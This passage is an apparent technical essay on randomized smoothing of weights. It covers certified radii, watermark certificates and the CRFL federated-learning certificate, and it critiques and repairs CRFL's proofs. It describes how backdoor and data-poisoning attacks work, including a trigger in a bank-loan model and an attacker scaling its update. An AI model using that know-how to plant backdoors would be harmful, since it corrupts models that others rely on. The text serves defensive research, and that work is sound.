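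The search ranges over infinitely many distributions, but its Lagrangian dual has only two unknowns. One of them, λ, is a price on divergence, and the other, κ, enforces the requirement that probabilities add up to 1. Once these are set, one can solve the problem separately at each point v. The worst ν multiplies the density of ρ at v by

exp( (κ − φ(v))/λ − 1 ),

where φ(v) is +1 if the network with weights v returns A, −1 if it returns B, and 0 otherwise. Since φ takes only three values, ν merely moves probability between three regions.

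Solving for the two unknowns shows how the cheapest tie comes about. The probability of A shrinks by a factor of √(p_B/p_A) and that of B grows by √(p_A/p_B), which makes both equal to √(p_A p_B). Everything is then divided by the new total,

Z = 1 − p_A − p_B + 2√(p_A p_B) = 1 − (√p_A − √p_B)².

The divergence of this distribution from ρ is exactly −log Z, the limit in the theorem. For p_A = 0.7 and p_B = 0.1, the divergence is 0.316, and A and B tie at 36% each.

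To turn the condition into a distance, take the logarithm of the likelihood ratio from the half-space proof and average it over draws from the cloud around w′. The average of δ·(v − w) is ‖δ‖², so the divergence is ‖δ‖²/σ² − ‖δ‖²/(2σ²), or

D_KL = ‖w′ − w‖² / (2σ²).

The KL certificate therefore covers every w′ within a distance of

R_KL = σ √( −2 log( 1 − (√p_A − √p_B)² ) ).

### How much the KL route gives up

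The table compares the two certified radii in weight space for the same votes. Xie and colleagues use the first pair of probabilities in a numerical study, and the others come from the earlier voting examples.

| p_A and p_B | Where they come from | KL radius | Half-space radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 and 0.1 | Fixed by assumption | 0.79σ | 0.90σ |
| 0.771 and 0.179 | 830 and 120 votes out of 1,000, Hoeffding | 0.68σ | 0.83σ |
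| 0.941 and 0.059 | 1,000 unanimous votes, Hoeffding | 1.23σ | 1.56σ |
| 0.993 and 0.007 | 1,000 unanimous votes, exact binomial | 1.89σ | 2.46σ |

The KL radius is smaller by about an eighth in the first row and by more than a fifth in the last two. In a two-class vote, the reduction approaches 29% as p_A approaches 1. The rows for unanimous votes also show the largest radius that 1,000 copies can certify for any network. With Hoeffding's inequality, this maximum is 1.56σ even by the better method, so replacing Hoeffding's inequality with the exact bound increases the radius more here than replacing the KL certificate does.

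The KL route certifies a shorter distance because it also covers distributions that no change of the weights could produce. Its worst case takes the original distribution of noisy weights, lowers the density wherever the network returns A, and raises it wherever the network returns B, with a jump at each boundary between them. Changing the weights can only shift the whole distribution. The half-space proof covers only shifts, so it can certify a longer distance.

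Other divergences have a similar weakness. KL is the order-one member of the Rényi family of divergences. Khilji and colleagues give a formula for the whole family, which at order one becomes the condition in *CRFL*. Choosing the best order raises the first three KL radii in the table only to 0.80σ, 0.69σ and 1.26σ. Cullen and colleagues report that, for input smoothing, worst-case half-space proofs have performed better than those based on differential privacy or Rényi divergence. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) still uses the two Φ bounds from the half-space proof for Gaussian noise.

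*Extensions and limitations of randomized smoothing for robustness guarantees* (Hayes, 2020) compares more divergences for noise added to inputs. The radius from total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities two distributions give to any event, nearly matches the half-space radius when two classes are almost tied, but falls below it when the vote is lopsided. Hayes ranks KL below the chi-squared divergence, but his KL formula is for a Gaussian with variance σ²/2. For variance σ², the KL radius is √2 times his and, in a two-class vote, equals the chi-squared radius.

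Someone who already has a bound on the distance between two sets of weights has no reason to accept the loss that comes with the KL route. That route is useful when the difference between two models is no longer a plain shift of a Gaussian, as in federated learning, where training continues after the attack and the server adds noise in every round. By the data processing inequality, putting two distributions through the same random step never increases their KL divergence. In *CRFL*, Xie and colleagues also bound how much each round reduces the divergence, so later honest training strengthens the certificate. Khilji and colleagues note that the half-space bound also still holds when both models are processed identically, but *CRFL* has no corresponding reduction factor for it.

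The dual problem is also easy to adapt. Dvijotham and colleagues use it with many kinds of noise, including some for which the worst case is not a half-space. *Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier* applies the same derivation to noise in both the weights and the input.

### Guarantees for a number instead of a class

Sometimes the quantity of interest is a number f(w) computed from the weights, such as the network's accuracy on a fixed set of images. Each noisy copy then has a score instead of a vote, and the smoothed value is the median score. *Detection as Regression* (2020) introduced this percentile smoothing for noise on the input, to certify the boxes that a detector draws around objects. Bansal and colleagues applied it to noise on the weights.

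After any change to the weights shorter than r, the median score of the noisy copies is guaranteed to be at least the Φ(−r/σ) quantile of the scores before the change. For r = σ this is the 15.9th percentile, because Φ(−1) = 0.159. If the copies have a median accuracy of 80% and only 15.9% of them score below 72%, then the noisy copies of any network within a distance σ have a median accuracy of at least 72%.

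The proof again uses the half-space bound. Let a be the old percentile of rank Φ(−r/σ). The old cloud has at most Φ(−r/σ) of its probability in the region of weight space where f is below a. Shifting the cloud by less than r keeps this probability below Φ(−r/σ + r/σ) = Φ(0) = 1/2. Fewer than half of the new copies can therefore score below a, so their median is at least a. The same argument in the other direction shows that the new median is at most the old percentile of rank Φ(r/σ), which is the 84.1st for r = σ.

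Certifying the mean score instead usually gives a weaker guarantee. For a score between 0 and 1, the general theorem behind smoothing guarantees that a mean of 0.80 stays above Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.80) − 1) = 0.44 after a change of length σ. This bound is low because it must hold even if every copy scores either 0 or 1. The percentile bound depends on how closely the scores cluster, so it gives 72% in the example. *Detection as Regression* adds that extreme values can distort a mean, and that the percentile guarantee holds even for unbounded quantities.

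As with votes, the estimate must allow for sampling error. With 10,000 noisy copies and α = 0.001, a safe estimate of the 15.9th percentile is roughly the 1,470th lowest score, rather than the 1,587th. The percentile is harder to estimate as r grows, because r = 2σ requires the 2.3rd percentile and r = 3σ requires the 0.13th. When r exceeds about 3.2σ, even the lowest of 10,000 scores is not a reliable bound.

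### Changes outside the certified ball

Each certificate covers a ball of weights w′ around w for a single input x. If an attacker alters x, the regions of weight space that produce each class change shape, so the old p_A and p_B no longer apply.

The ball also contains only networks with the same architecture, since the distance compares each weight with its counterpart. Pruning sets some weights to zero, which moves the network by the square root of the sum of the squared weights removed. If a smaller network is trained to imitate the original, its distance from the original is undefined because the two have different numbers of weights. Even a change that leaves every answer the same, such as swapping two hidden neurons along with all their connections, may move the weights well outside the ball.

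The guarantee holds for the vote, not for the network without noise. In the one-weight example with w = 0, the vote among noisy copies returns A, and a certificate for A is valid even though the network itself returns B. Anyone who relies on the guarantee must therefore run the vote, which requires access to the weights. For this reason, Bansal and colleagues class their certified watermark as white-box. An owner who can only query a suspected copy cannot add noise to its weights, so the certificate does not apply to the copy's answers.

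## How much weight noise a network can bear

The certified radius in weight space is σ times a number that depends only on the votes. More noise therefore gives a larger radius, but only while the noisy copies still agree. With 10,000 copies and α = 0.001, a unanimous vote gives a radius of about 3.2σ, so certifying a prediction against weight changes of length 1 requires a σ of at least 0.31.

A two-class linear classifier illustrates the whole pattern. Suppose, as in the earlier example, the nearest weights that change its answer are 0.02 away. The table gives the radius that a typical vote of 10,000 noisy copies would certify.

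| σ | Winner's probability under the noise | Certified radius in weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | almost 100% | 0.003 |
| 0.005 | 99.997% | 0.016 |
| 0.01 | 97.7% | 0.019 |
| 0.04 | 69.1% | 0.018 |
| 0.2 | 54.0% | 0.012 |
| 1 | 50.8% | none (abstain) |

At low noise, the number of votes limits the certified radius. As the noise σ increases, the radius levels off just below the true distance to the decision boundary, then shrinks because a large σ multiplies the small sampling error in a close vote. A deep network usually fails at lower noise, since noise in one layer also disturbs the input to the next.

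Low noise limits the distance that can be certified. In *Provably Unlearnable Data Examples*, Wang, Xue and colleagues (2024) took 1,000 noisy copies of ResNet-18, a standard image classifier with about 11 million weights, and certified a bound on their accuracy. The largest distance they could certify was 0.10 at σ = 0.1, 0.25 at σ = 0.2 and 0.50 at σ = 0.4. At larger distances the procedure abstained.

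### The length of the noise

As with input smoothing, the noise is far longer than any of these radii. If each of d weights receives independent noise with standard deviation σ, the squared length of the noise vector averages σ²d, so its length is close to σ√d. A logistic regression for MNIST has 7,850 weights (784 pixels times ten classes, plus ten constants). At σ = 0.01, its noise has a length of about 0.9, and the radius certified by the vote of 830 to 120 from the earlier sections is about a hundredth of that. For ResNet-18 at σ = 1, the noise has a length of about 3,300.

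A network can tolerate noise in its weights because the noise is spread over all directions. The noise moves the weights by only about σ along any one direction, including the most damaging one, however many weights there are. Most of the other directions hardly affect the network's prediction for a given input.

Jiang and colleagues tested deliberate and random weight changes on ResNet-18 models trained without noise on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. A deliberate change of length 2 removed almost all of a watermark and left the model's accuracy intact. Random noise at σ = 0.01 has a length of about 33, yet the majority vote among noisy copies still returned the owner's label for every trigger image.

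A certificate's radius measures distance over all the weights together. Wang and colleagues trained ResNet-18 ten times from different random starting points and found that corresponding weights differed with a standard deviation of 0.01. They argue that a certificate with σ = 0.25 and a radius of 1 can cover such differences because the noise on each weight is much larger. But over 11 million weights, differences of 0.01 add up to a distance of about 33, well outside the radius. A network at that distance is also not a typical noisy copy, since those lie about 830 from the centre. The guarantee applies to random noisy copies and does not extend to a particular network much closer to the centre.

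The number of weights affects how large σ can be. Each unit in a layer multiplies its n inputs by n weights and adds up the results. Noise on the weights adds a random amount to this sum, with standard deviation σ√n times the typical size of an input. In the widest layers of ResNet-18, n is 4,608 and √n is 68. A common rule initialises these weights with a standard deviation of √(2/n), or about 0.02, so noise at σ = 0.01 is half as large as the weights were before training.

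This fits the results of Jiang and colleagues, who used σ = 0.01 for models trained without noise and had to raise it to 0.015 before the methods they compared differed at zero distance. If an ordinary ResNet-18 can bear noise of only about σ = 0.01, a vote of 10,000 copies can certify a distance of at most about 0.03 in weight space. The deliberate change that removed the watermark was about sixty times as long.

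### One function, many radii

Distances in weight space also depend on how the network is parameterised. Multiplying every weight of a logistic regression by 10, including the biases, makes every score ten times larger, so the winning class never changes. Multiplying σ by 10 as well keeps the votes the same but makes the certified radius ten times larger.

Most image networks allow the same trick layer by layer because they use batch normalisation, which subtracts the mean of a layer's outputs and divides by their standard deviation. Multiplying the layer's weights by a constant c also multiplies the mean and standard deviation by c, so c cancels. At test time a network normally uses stored values of these statistics, which have to be rescaled along with the weights. Noise of size cσ on the enlarged weights then has the same effect as noise of size σ on the originals, so the radius grows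 by a factor of c.

Networks built from ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero, have a further freedom. One can multiply the weights into a unit by c and divide the weights out of it by c without changing the function. Take a network with one input, x = 1, and one hidden unit, which returns class A when

w₂ · max(0, w₁x) > 0.5.

Networks with weights (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) give the same output for every x. The nearest weights that change the answer are 0.41 away from (1, 1), but reducing the second weight of (10, 0.1) by 0.05 is enough to change it. At σ = 0.1, more than 99.9% of the noisy copies of the first network vote for A, compared with about 69% for the second.

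Dividing the radius by the length of the weight vector removes part of the problem, because a relative distance is unaffected when all the weights grow together. *Towards Robust Model Watermark via Reducing Parametric Vulnerability* (Gan, Li and colleagues, 2023) measures changes this way because the size of a meaningful change varies between architectures. Moving the weights of one of its watermarked networks by 3% of their length in the worst direction was enough to remove the watermark, while ordinary fine-tuning moved them by 14%. Relative distance does not correct for rebalancing between layers, as in the ReLU example, where the relative distances are 29% and 0.5%.

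Noise scaled by layer deals with both. Give each layer ℓ its own noise level σ_ℓ, in proportion to the typical size of its weights. The two ReLU networks then produce identical votes. Dividing each layer's weights by σ_ℓ turns the noise into a standard Gaussian, so the theorem applies in the rescaled space, and the answer is safe against any set of changes δ_ℓ with

Σ_ℓ ‖δ_ℓ‖² / σ_ℓ² < ¼ (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))².

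The certified region is now an ellipsoid. If the right-hand side is 4 and two layers have noise levels of 0.01 and 0.1, the certificate covers changes of up to 0.02 in the first layer alone, up to 0.2 in the second alone, or up to 0.012 in the first and 0.16 in the second together. Like a single σ, the noise levels must stay fixed while the weights change. An owner would therefore compute them once, from the original model, and use them for every suspected copy.

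Wang and colleagues use one σ for the whole network, but they suspect that layers differ in sensitivity and, for efficiency, recommend a different noise level for each layer in both training and certification. The dependence on scale seems a stronger reason to do this, since certified radii from different networks are not comparable without some such convention. In *CRFL*, the server caps the length of the weight vector in every round, which at least limits how far the scale can drift.

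The choice of distance also matters. If the attacker may change every weight slightly, the natural measure is the largest change to any one weight. In a network with 11 million weights, an ℓ2 radius of 1 covers such an attack only up to 0.0003 per weight, because changing each of d weights by ε gives an ℓ2 distance of ε√d. *Dimension-Independent Certified Neural Network Watermarks via Mollifier Smoothing* argues that smoothing-based watermark certificates in general have this problem, and give no meaningful protection in high dimensions when the distance emphasises the largest single changes more than ℓ2 does.

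### Training the copies to agree

A network trained with noise added to its weights can tolerate far more of it. To embed the watermark, Bansal and colleagues alternate between training on batches of ordinary images without noise and training on batches of trigger images with noise added to the weights.

1. They divide the range from zero to the maximum noise level into k equal steps.
2. At each level they draw t noise vectors, add each in turn to the current weights, and compute the gradient that would make the noisy network give the trigger labels.
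3. They average all these gradients and apply the result to the weights without noise.

The average approximates the gradient of the smoothed model, so each update moves the weights towards a region where most noisy copies give the right label. Large noise on all the weights at once made training unstable, so the noise level rises in steps. The trigger steps begin only after five epochs (passes through the data) of normal training, which also helps keep training stable and recovers some of the lost accuracy.

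The experiments used k = 20 and t = 100. With those values, the algorithm as printed would need 2,000 gradients for every trigger batch, but the paper's text describes an average over 100 draws. Bansal and colleagues report that embedding the watermark roughly doubled the computing time.

Jiang and colleagues train in much the same way, following a normal update with one on the average loss of several noisy models. This training let them use σ = 1 for watermarks, a hundred times the level they chose for models trained without noise, though their certificates on CIFAR-10 were strongest at a lower level, σ = 0.5.

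Both schemes add noise only while the network learns the trigger set. Wang and colleagues add noise while training on the whole dataset, which is closer to what a smoothed classifier would need. They wait until the training error falls below 50% and then raise the noise in steps of 0.05, up to 0.25 in the main experiments. In general, their certificates were tightest when the training noise matched the noise used for certification. But their experiments show little about how much accuracy a network keeps under noise, because the researchers deliberately alter the training images so that a network can learn almost nothing useful from them. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was about 10% with or without noise, no better than guessing.

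Another approach replaces random noise with the worst change one can find. At each step, Gan and colleagues move the weights by 2% of their length in the direction that most damages the watermark, then train the network to recover the watermark from there. At first this brought no improvement. The trigger images had different batch-normalisation statistics from ordinary images, so the training conditions did not match those of an attacker using ordinary images. The method worked once they took the statistics from ordinary images.

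Adding noise to the weights changes the mean and spread of a layer's outputs, so the stored normalisation statistics no longer fit the noisy copy. They can be recomputed for each copy, but the copy's answer then depends on the images used to recompute them. The certificate is valid whether the statistics are kept or recomputed, provided that this choice and any images used are fixed in advance, but the number of copies that agree may be very different.

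### The price in accuracy

Bansal and colleagues give the clearest figures for how much noisy training lowers accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 trained without noise had a test accuracy of 89.3%. Training with noise lowered it as follows:

| Noise level σ | Test accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|
| no noise | 89.3% |
| 1.0 | 86.0% |
| 1.1 | 84.6% |
| 1.2 | 84.2% |

All these models used only half of the training images, because the other half was reserved for the attacker. At σ = 1.5, training failed with the same settings but worked with different ones. Raising σ from 1.0 to 1.2 lowered accuracy by 1.8 percentage points and raised the guaranteed trigger-set accuracy at a distance of 1 from 51% to 98%. At σ = 1, accuracy fell less on two other datasets, from 99.5% to 99.4% on MNIST and from 68.3% to 67.2% on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes.

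These appear to be the accuracies of the trained network itself, without noise. A weight-smoothed classifier needs its noisy copies to classify ordinary images correctly, and this training does nothing to ensure that. The 3.3 points lost on CIFAR-10 are therefore the loss from certifying a watermark, and certifying a classifier at the same σ could reduce accuracy much more.

### What σ = 1 means for a ResNet-18

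A noise level of 1 is hard to reconcile with the 0.01 that an ordinary ResNet-18 can tolerate. The paper and its appendix specify noise from N(0, σ²I), and the conference slides by Bansal and colleagues also describe adding Gaussian noise to the weights. None of them mentions scaling the noise by weight or layer. If it is unscaled, the noise in the widest layers is about 50 times the usual initial size of the weights.

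Noisy training might make this possible by enlarging the weights. Batch normalisation makes larger weights harmless, and the same noise disturbs them less. The paper doesn't report weight norms, which would be needed to confirm this. The task is also easier than it sounds, because every image in one of the three trigger sets, photographs with text printed over them, has the same label. The noisy copies could agree on that label even if they could no longer tell different objects apart.

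Alternatively, the released code may scale the noise in a way that the paper omits. The published descriptions do not settle this, and the radii depend on it. If the noise is unscaled, a certified radius of 1 is a plain distance and can be compared with the mildest removal attacks in the paper, which moved the CIFAR-10 weights by 2 to 3 in the first epoch. If the code multiplies the noise in some layer by 0.01, that radius covers changes of only up to 0.01 in that layer, and the comparison is wrong.

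A network's weights can be rescaled freely, so a distance between weights needs a reference for comparison. Bansal and colleagues provide a good one by searching for the weight changes that most reduce the model's ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10. A change of length 0.6 reduced it to 80.5%, one of length 1.2 to 56.1%, and one of length 1.8 to 8.4%, no better than guessing. Rescaling the whole network would multiply these distances and the certified radii by the same factor. So if both are in the same units, a radius of about 1 is more than half the length of a deliberate change that can reduce the model to guessing.

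### Large models

Experiments on language models give only a rough idea of how much noise a large network can bear. Gan and Isola, like Dufour and colleagues, voted only among their best copies, so their results do not show how a typical copy performs. Khan and T measured unselected copies and found that noise the size of four-bit rounding error already did serious damage, but their model was small.

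A certificate for a large model would probably have a tiny radius. Suppose a model with seven billion weights could tolerate noise of σ = 0.001 on every weight. The noise vector would have a length of about 84, but 10,000 noisy copies that all agreed would certify a radius of only 0.0032. Converting the model from 32-bit numbers to the 16-bit format bfloat16 would change the weights by much more. For weights of around 0.02, the rounding errors are typically 0.000035 each, which over seven billion weights adds up to a distance of about 3. That is some 900 times the certified radius, though the conversion would probably change few answers.

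Noisy training could raise the tolerable σ, as it did for ResNet-18, but each update would need gradients from several noisy copies of a very large model. Adding noise to only some of the weights, such as a low-rank adapter, would take less compute. The certificate would then cover only changes to the adapter, not an attacker's edits to the rest of the model. The certified radius would also still depend on the scale of the weights. A low-rank adapter is usually a product of two matrices, so multiplying the first by 10 and dividing the second by 10 can change the radius without changing any of the model's answers.

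## Federated learning: from poisoned data to a bounded change in the weights

*CRFL* bounds how far poisoned data can move the weights, which turns a certificate in weight space into one against poisoned data. The argument combines a bound on the change in the round of the attack, a bound on how much of that change remains after later training, and the majority vote over noisy copies of the weights.

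### Training together, and attacking from inside

In federated learning, participants called clients train a shared model without handing over their data. In each round, a central server sends them the current weights. Each client trains the model for some steps on its own data and sends back the change in the weights, called its update. The server averages the updates and adds the result to the shared weights. Xie, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning*, name Google's Gboard keyboard and Apple's Siri among the products that use a version of federated learning with added privacy protection.

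Because the server never sees the training data, a dishonest client can put anything into it. *A Whole-Process Certifiably Robust Aggregation Method Against Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of banks that jointly train a model to predict whether borrowers will repay. One bank picks a particular number of mortgage accounts as its trigger and labels every record with that number "Charged Off". Its rivals then turn away good customers who have that many accounts, and the attacker may take them on.

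Xie and colleagues study an attack in which a few of the N clients attack together in a single round and train honestly in every other. In the attack round, each of them adds a pattern δ to some of the examples in every training batch and changes their labels to a target class, to create a backdoor. It then multiplies its update by a factor γ before sending it. With 20 equally weighted clients, averaging divides each update by 20, so a factor of 20 would restore the attacker's update to its full size. Later rounds use only clean data, but they start from weights that the attack has changed.

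### What the server does in each round

The clients train as usual, and the server does the following.

1. It averages the updates and adds the average to the weights it sent out.
2. It clips the new weights w. If their length ‖w‖ exceeds a limit ρ, it multiplies them all by ρ/‖w‖, so that the length becomes exactly ρ.
3. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every weight and sends the result to the clients.

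In the last round, the server clips the weights and then makes the 1,000 noisy copies that will vote, instead of sending out a noisy version.

The limit ρ rises slowly during training so that the model can keep learning. In the MNIST experiment, which trains a logistic regression, ρ is 2 + 0.1t in round t. Clipping also keeps the noise from accumulating. Each round's noise has a length of about 0.9, so without clipping, ten rounds of noise would add up to a length of about 2.8.

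### The damage in the attack round

The proof compares the poisoned training run with an imaginary clean one. Both have the same weights until the attack.

The first step is to bound the pattern's effect on a single batch. Training updates the weights using the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights. Suppose the gradient for one example changes by at most L per unit change in its input. If q of the n examples in a batch carry the pattern δ, the average gradient over the batch changes by at most (q/n)L‖δ‖.

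The attacker then takes τ training steps with learning rate η. After the first step, the poisoned and clean runs have different weights, so even their clean examples produce different gradients, which could drive the runs further apart. To rule this out, Xie and colleagues assume that the loss is convex (it has no separate valleys) and β-smooth (its gradient changes by at most β per unit of distance in weight space). If η is at most 1/β, the attacker's final weights are at most 2τη(q/n)L‖δ‖ from those that clean data would have produced.

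The attacker's scaling multiplies this distance by γ, and averaging multiplies it by the client's share of the average, a. The honest clients' updates are the same in both runs and cancel. With one attacker, the shared weights therefore differ by at most

2 a γ τ η (q/n) L ‖δ‖.

Clipping does not increase the distance. After the server adds noise, each run has a Gaussian distribution over possible weights, and the KL divergence between the two distributions is at most the square of this distance divided by 2σ².

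In the imaginary clean run, the attacking client also multiplies its update by γ. Xie and colleagues argue that this does not harm the model, because scaling a clean update is like using a higher learning rate. The certificate compares the poisoned model with a model that has no backdoor but was trained with one client having ten times its normal influence, so it does not cover the effect of the scaling itself.

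### The rounds that follow

After the attack, all clients use clean data, so both runs go through the same random process from different starting points. Each round clips the weights to within ρ of the origin and then adds noise, which gives a distribution centred on the clipped weights. The centres for the two runs are at most 2ρ apart. Even at that distance the distributions overlap slightly, and weights in the overlap could have come from either run.

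Xie and colleagues turn this into a bound on the KL divergence. Each later round multiplies it by at most

2Φ(ρ/σ) − 1,

which is the total variation distance between two clouds whose centres are 2ρ apart. The factor is always below 1. In principle, then, enough clean rounds would shrink any difference to nothing, and the certified radius would grow without limit.

The vote completes the argument. The server cannot know whether its model is poisoned, so it supposes that it is and asks whether the clean model would have answered the same. It would have, if the remaining divergence is below the limit that p_A and p_B set in the KL certificate. Solving for the length of the pattern gives Corollary 1 of the paper. For a given test input, the clean and poisoned models agree for every pattern shorter than

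RAD = √( −log(1 − (√p_A − √p_B)²) σ² / (2 K L² S P) ),

where

S = Σ_i (a_i γ_i τ_i η_i q_i/n_i)², summed over the attacking clients, and

P = Π_t (2Φ(ρ_t/σ_t) − 1), multiplied over the rounds after the attack.

The table defines the symbols and gives their values in the MNIST experiment, where 20 clients each hold an equal share of the training images and the attack occurs in round 10.

| Symbol | Meaning | MNIST value |
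|---|---|---|
| K (R in the paper) | number of attacking clients | 1 |
| a_i (p_i in the paper) | attacker's share of the average | 1/20 |
| γ_i | factor by which the attacker scales its update | 10 |
| τ_i | training steps the attacker takes in the round | 30 |
| η_i | learning rate | 0.001 |
| q_i/n_i | poisoned fraction of each batch | 5/100 |
| L | largest change in the gradient per unit change in a training input | 4.12 |
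| ρ_t | limit on the length of the weights | 3 in round 10 |
| σ, σ_t | noise level in the attack round and in round t | 0.01 |
| p_A, p_B | bounds from a unanimous vote of 1,000 | 0.941, 0.059 |

A lemma for logistic regression gives L = √(2 + 2ρ + ρ²), which is √17 for ρ = 3.

Multiplying the attacker's five numbers gives 0.05 × 10 × 30 × 0.001 × 0.05 = 0.00075. A pattern of length 1 can therefore move the shared weights by at most 2 × 0.00075 × 4.12 = 0.0062. The KL certificate guarantees a unanimous vote against a weight change of up to 1.23σ, or 0.0123. Dividing 0.0123 by 0.0062 gives the certified radius measured in training inputs, about 2.0. A pattern of that length could turn four pixels from black to white in each poisoned image.

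The radius describes the pattern added to the training images. The test image stays fixed, whether or not it contains the pattern. If it does, the certificate means that the clean model would have given that image the same class.

### Later rounds add nothing to the bound

The calculation above left out P, the product of the factors for the later rounds. With ρ = 3 and σ = 0.01, the ratio ρ/σ is 300, and 2Φ(300) − 1 differs from 1 by about 10 to the power −19,546. Raising the limit ρ increases the ratio further. No feasible number of clean rounds would noticeably change the radius.

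Xie and colleagues noticed that more rounds did not increase the largest certified radius, and they attribute this to numerical problems in computing Φ. A computer rounds the factor to exactly 1, but perfect arithmetic would give practically the same radius. They also recommend keeping ρ/σ below the threshold at which the effect disappears, but doing so is not realistic for this model. At a ratio of 3, a hundred later rounds would increase the radius by only 15%. At a ratio of 2, they would multiply it by ten, but the noise in each round would be about 44 times as long as the weight vector and would erase what the clients had learned.

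### Long images and changed labels

The lemma that gives L = 4.12 contains a mistake about the size of the inputs. Its proof scales every pixel to lie between 0 and 1 and then treats the whole image as having a length ‖x‖ of at most 1. But an image has 784 pixels, and a typical MNIST digit has a length of about 9.4. Following the same proof without this step gives

L = √(2 + 2ρ‖x‖ + ρ²‖x‖²) = 29.2,

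and the radius falls from 2.0 to 0.28. That is enough to change one pixel by 71 of the usual 255 brightness levels. A guarantee for every possible image, including an all-white one of length 28, would have a radius of only 0.10. The patterns that Xie and colleagues planted had a length of 0.1, so the correction matters less for their own attack than for the reported radii.

The lemma also compares two examples with the same label, whereas the attacker changes the labels to its target class. Xie and colleagues say L can also be derived for changed labels, but their experiments use the version for unchanged labels. The reported radii therefore cover the pattern but not the false labels.

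In logistic regression, the gradient for one image is the image multiplied by the difference between the predicted class probabilities and the true label, written as 1 for the right class and 0 for the others. Changing the label changes this difference by √2, and so changes the gradient by √2 × 9.4 = 13.3. Under the published bound, that alone could move the shared weights by 0.020, but a unanimous vote certifies changes of only up to 0.0123. So with these settings, the published proof can't certify anything against an attacker who changes labels.

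### One training run, one vote

A more basic problem is that the vote shares the server measures are not the probabilities the proof requires. The shrinking factor applies to probability distributions over all the noise that training might have drawn after the attack. But by the time the server counts votes, the noise from earlier rounds is fixed and has helped determine the final weights. The server makes 1,000 noisy copies of those weights, so only the last draw of noise varies between them.

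An example shows that the shrinking factor cannot apply to such a vote. Suppose the clients learn nothing after the attack, so that each later round only adds noise, and the weights stay below the limit ρ. If the clean and poisoned runs receive the same noise, the distance between their weights stays the same however many rounds follow. The noise in the vote does not grow either, so it cannot cover a greater distance. But the formula would raise the certified radius with every round. The difference between the two runs' distributions of weights, taken over all possible noise, does shrink, because each round spreads both distributions more widely around centres that remain the same distance apart.

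One remedy is to actually average over the training noise, which requires many training runs, whereas weight smoothing needs only one. Xie and colleagues do this in their 2022 paper on privacy. They define a class's score as its average confidence over all the randomness of training, and estimate it from 1,000 separately trained models. Their certificates do not require a convex loss, and they cover any poisoning by a limited number of clients. In a test on distinguishing handwritten zeros from ones, the certificates tolerated about four dishonest clients out of 200.

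With separate runs, the later rounds would help far more than the factor in *CRFL* suggests. *Privacy Amplification by Iteration* (2018) proves that later noise reduces the divergence between two runs when the steps between draws of noise do not push the weights apart. The proof spreads the initial distance over the rounds, so the noise in each round has to hide only a fraction of it. *Privacy of Noisy Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2022) gives the two lemmas behind this argument. One shows that each draw of noise can absorb part of the distance, and the other shows that the remainder does not grow in the next step.

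If a distance Δ is split equally among k draws of noise, each draw contributes a KL divergence of (Δ/k)²/(2σ²), and the total is Δ²/(2kσ²). A hundred draws would therefore multiply the certified radius by ten, for the same vote shares. *Privacy Amplification by Mixing and Diffusion Mechanisms* (2019) proves that the improvement is exponential in the number of steps if the loss is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards by at least a fixed amount everywhere. But models from separate runs would differ more than copies of one model, so they would probably agree less often.

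These results hold only if nobody releases the intermediate models. The vote in *CRFL* has the same restriction, because fixing the final weights of one run also fixes the noise that produced them.

### A repair that keeps the single run

Another repair keeps the single training run but gives up the shrinking. It does not appear in *CRFL*, but it needs only the half-space certificate and standard facts about gradient descent. It gives the clean and poisoned runs the same randomness: the same initial weights, the same choice of training examples and the same noise in every round. *Privacy Amplification by Iteration for ADMM with (Strongly) Convex Objective Functions* (2023) calls such a pairing the natural coupling.

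Hardt, Recht and Singer (2015), in *Train faster, generalize better*, use the same kind of comparison to bound how much one training example can influence a model. The argument here relies mostly on two of their lemmas. If a loss is convex and β-smooth and the learning rate is at most 2/β, taking a gradient step on that loss from each of two points does not increase the distance between them. Projecting both points onto a convex set does not increase it either, and clipping is a projection onto a ball.

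The distance between the two runs then develops as follows.

1. Before the attack it is zero, because the runs are identical.
2. In the attack round, each poisoned step is a clean step plus an extra push of length at most η(q/n)L‖δ‖. The clean steps do not increase the distance, so after τ steps the attacker's weights are off by at most τη(q/n)L‖δ‖. The factor of 2 in the published bound disappears.
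3. Scaling and averaging multiply this by aγ. Several attackers' contributions add up.
4. The server clips both sets of weights, which does not increase the distance, and adds the same noise to both, which leaves it unchanged.
5. In each later round, every client takes the same clean steps in both runs. None of these steps increases the distance, nor does averaging the clients' results, clipping the average or adding the same noise.

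The final weights of the two runs are therefore no further apart than they were after the attack round. The half-space certificate around the final weights now guarantees the same answer for any pattern with

‖δ‖ < σ_T (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)) / (2 L Σ_i a_i γ_i τ_i η_i q_i/n_i),

where σ_T is the noise level of the vote. This holds for whatever noise the training happened to draw, so the 1,000 copies of the final weights are the right ones to count. The learning rate in the MNIST experiment is low enough. For images with pixels between 0 and 1, β is at most 393, so any rate up to 0.005 will do.

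This proof does not depend on the noise added during training, so the guarantee would be just as valid if the server added no noise until the vote. Xie and colleagues consider the training noise more important than the noise in the vote, because it can cancel malicious updates early. That may be true of real attacks, but training noise can help the certificate only indirectly, for instance by producing weights whose noisy copies agree more often.

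The argument also applies to repeated attacks. Each attack round adds to the distance, so repeating the same attack over five rounds cuts the radius to a fifth.

L can also be tightened. A change to the image affects the gradient directly, by at most √2 per unit, and indirectly through the predicted probabilities, by at most ρ‖x‖/2 per unit. The indirect bound holds because the probabilities change at most half as fast as the scores that produce them. Adding the two bounds gives L = √2 + ρ‖x‖/2 = 15.5 for a typical digit, about half of the corrected 29.2.

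The table shows the radius for a unanimous vote of 1,000 copies in the MNIST experiment. Each row includes the changes from the rows above it.

| Change to the calculation | Certified radius in training inputs |
|---|---|
| As published | 2.0 |
| Images of length 9.4 instead of 1 | 0.28 |
| Same randomness in both runs, without the factor of 2 | 0.56 |
| Half-space certificate instead of KL | 0.71 |
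| Exact binomial bound instead of Hoeffding's inequality | 1.1 |
| Tighter value of L | 2.1 |
| Changed labels as well as the pattern | 1.3 |

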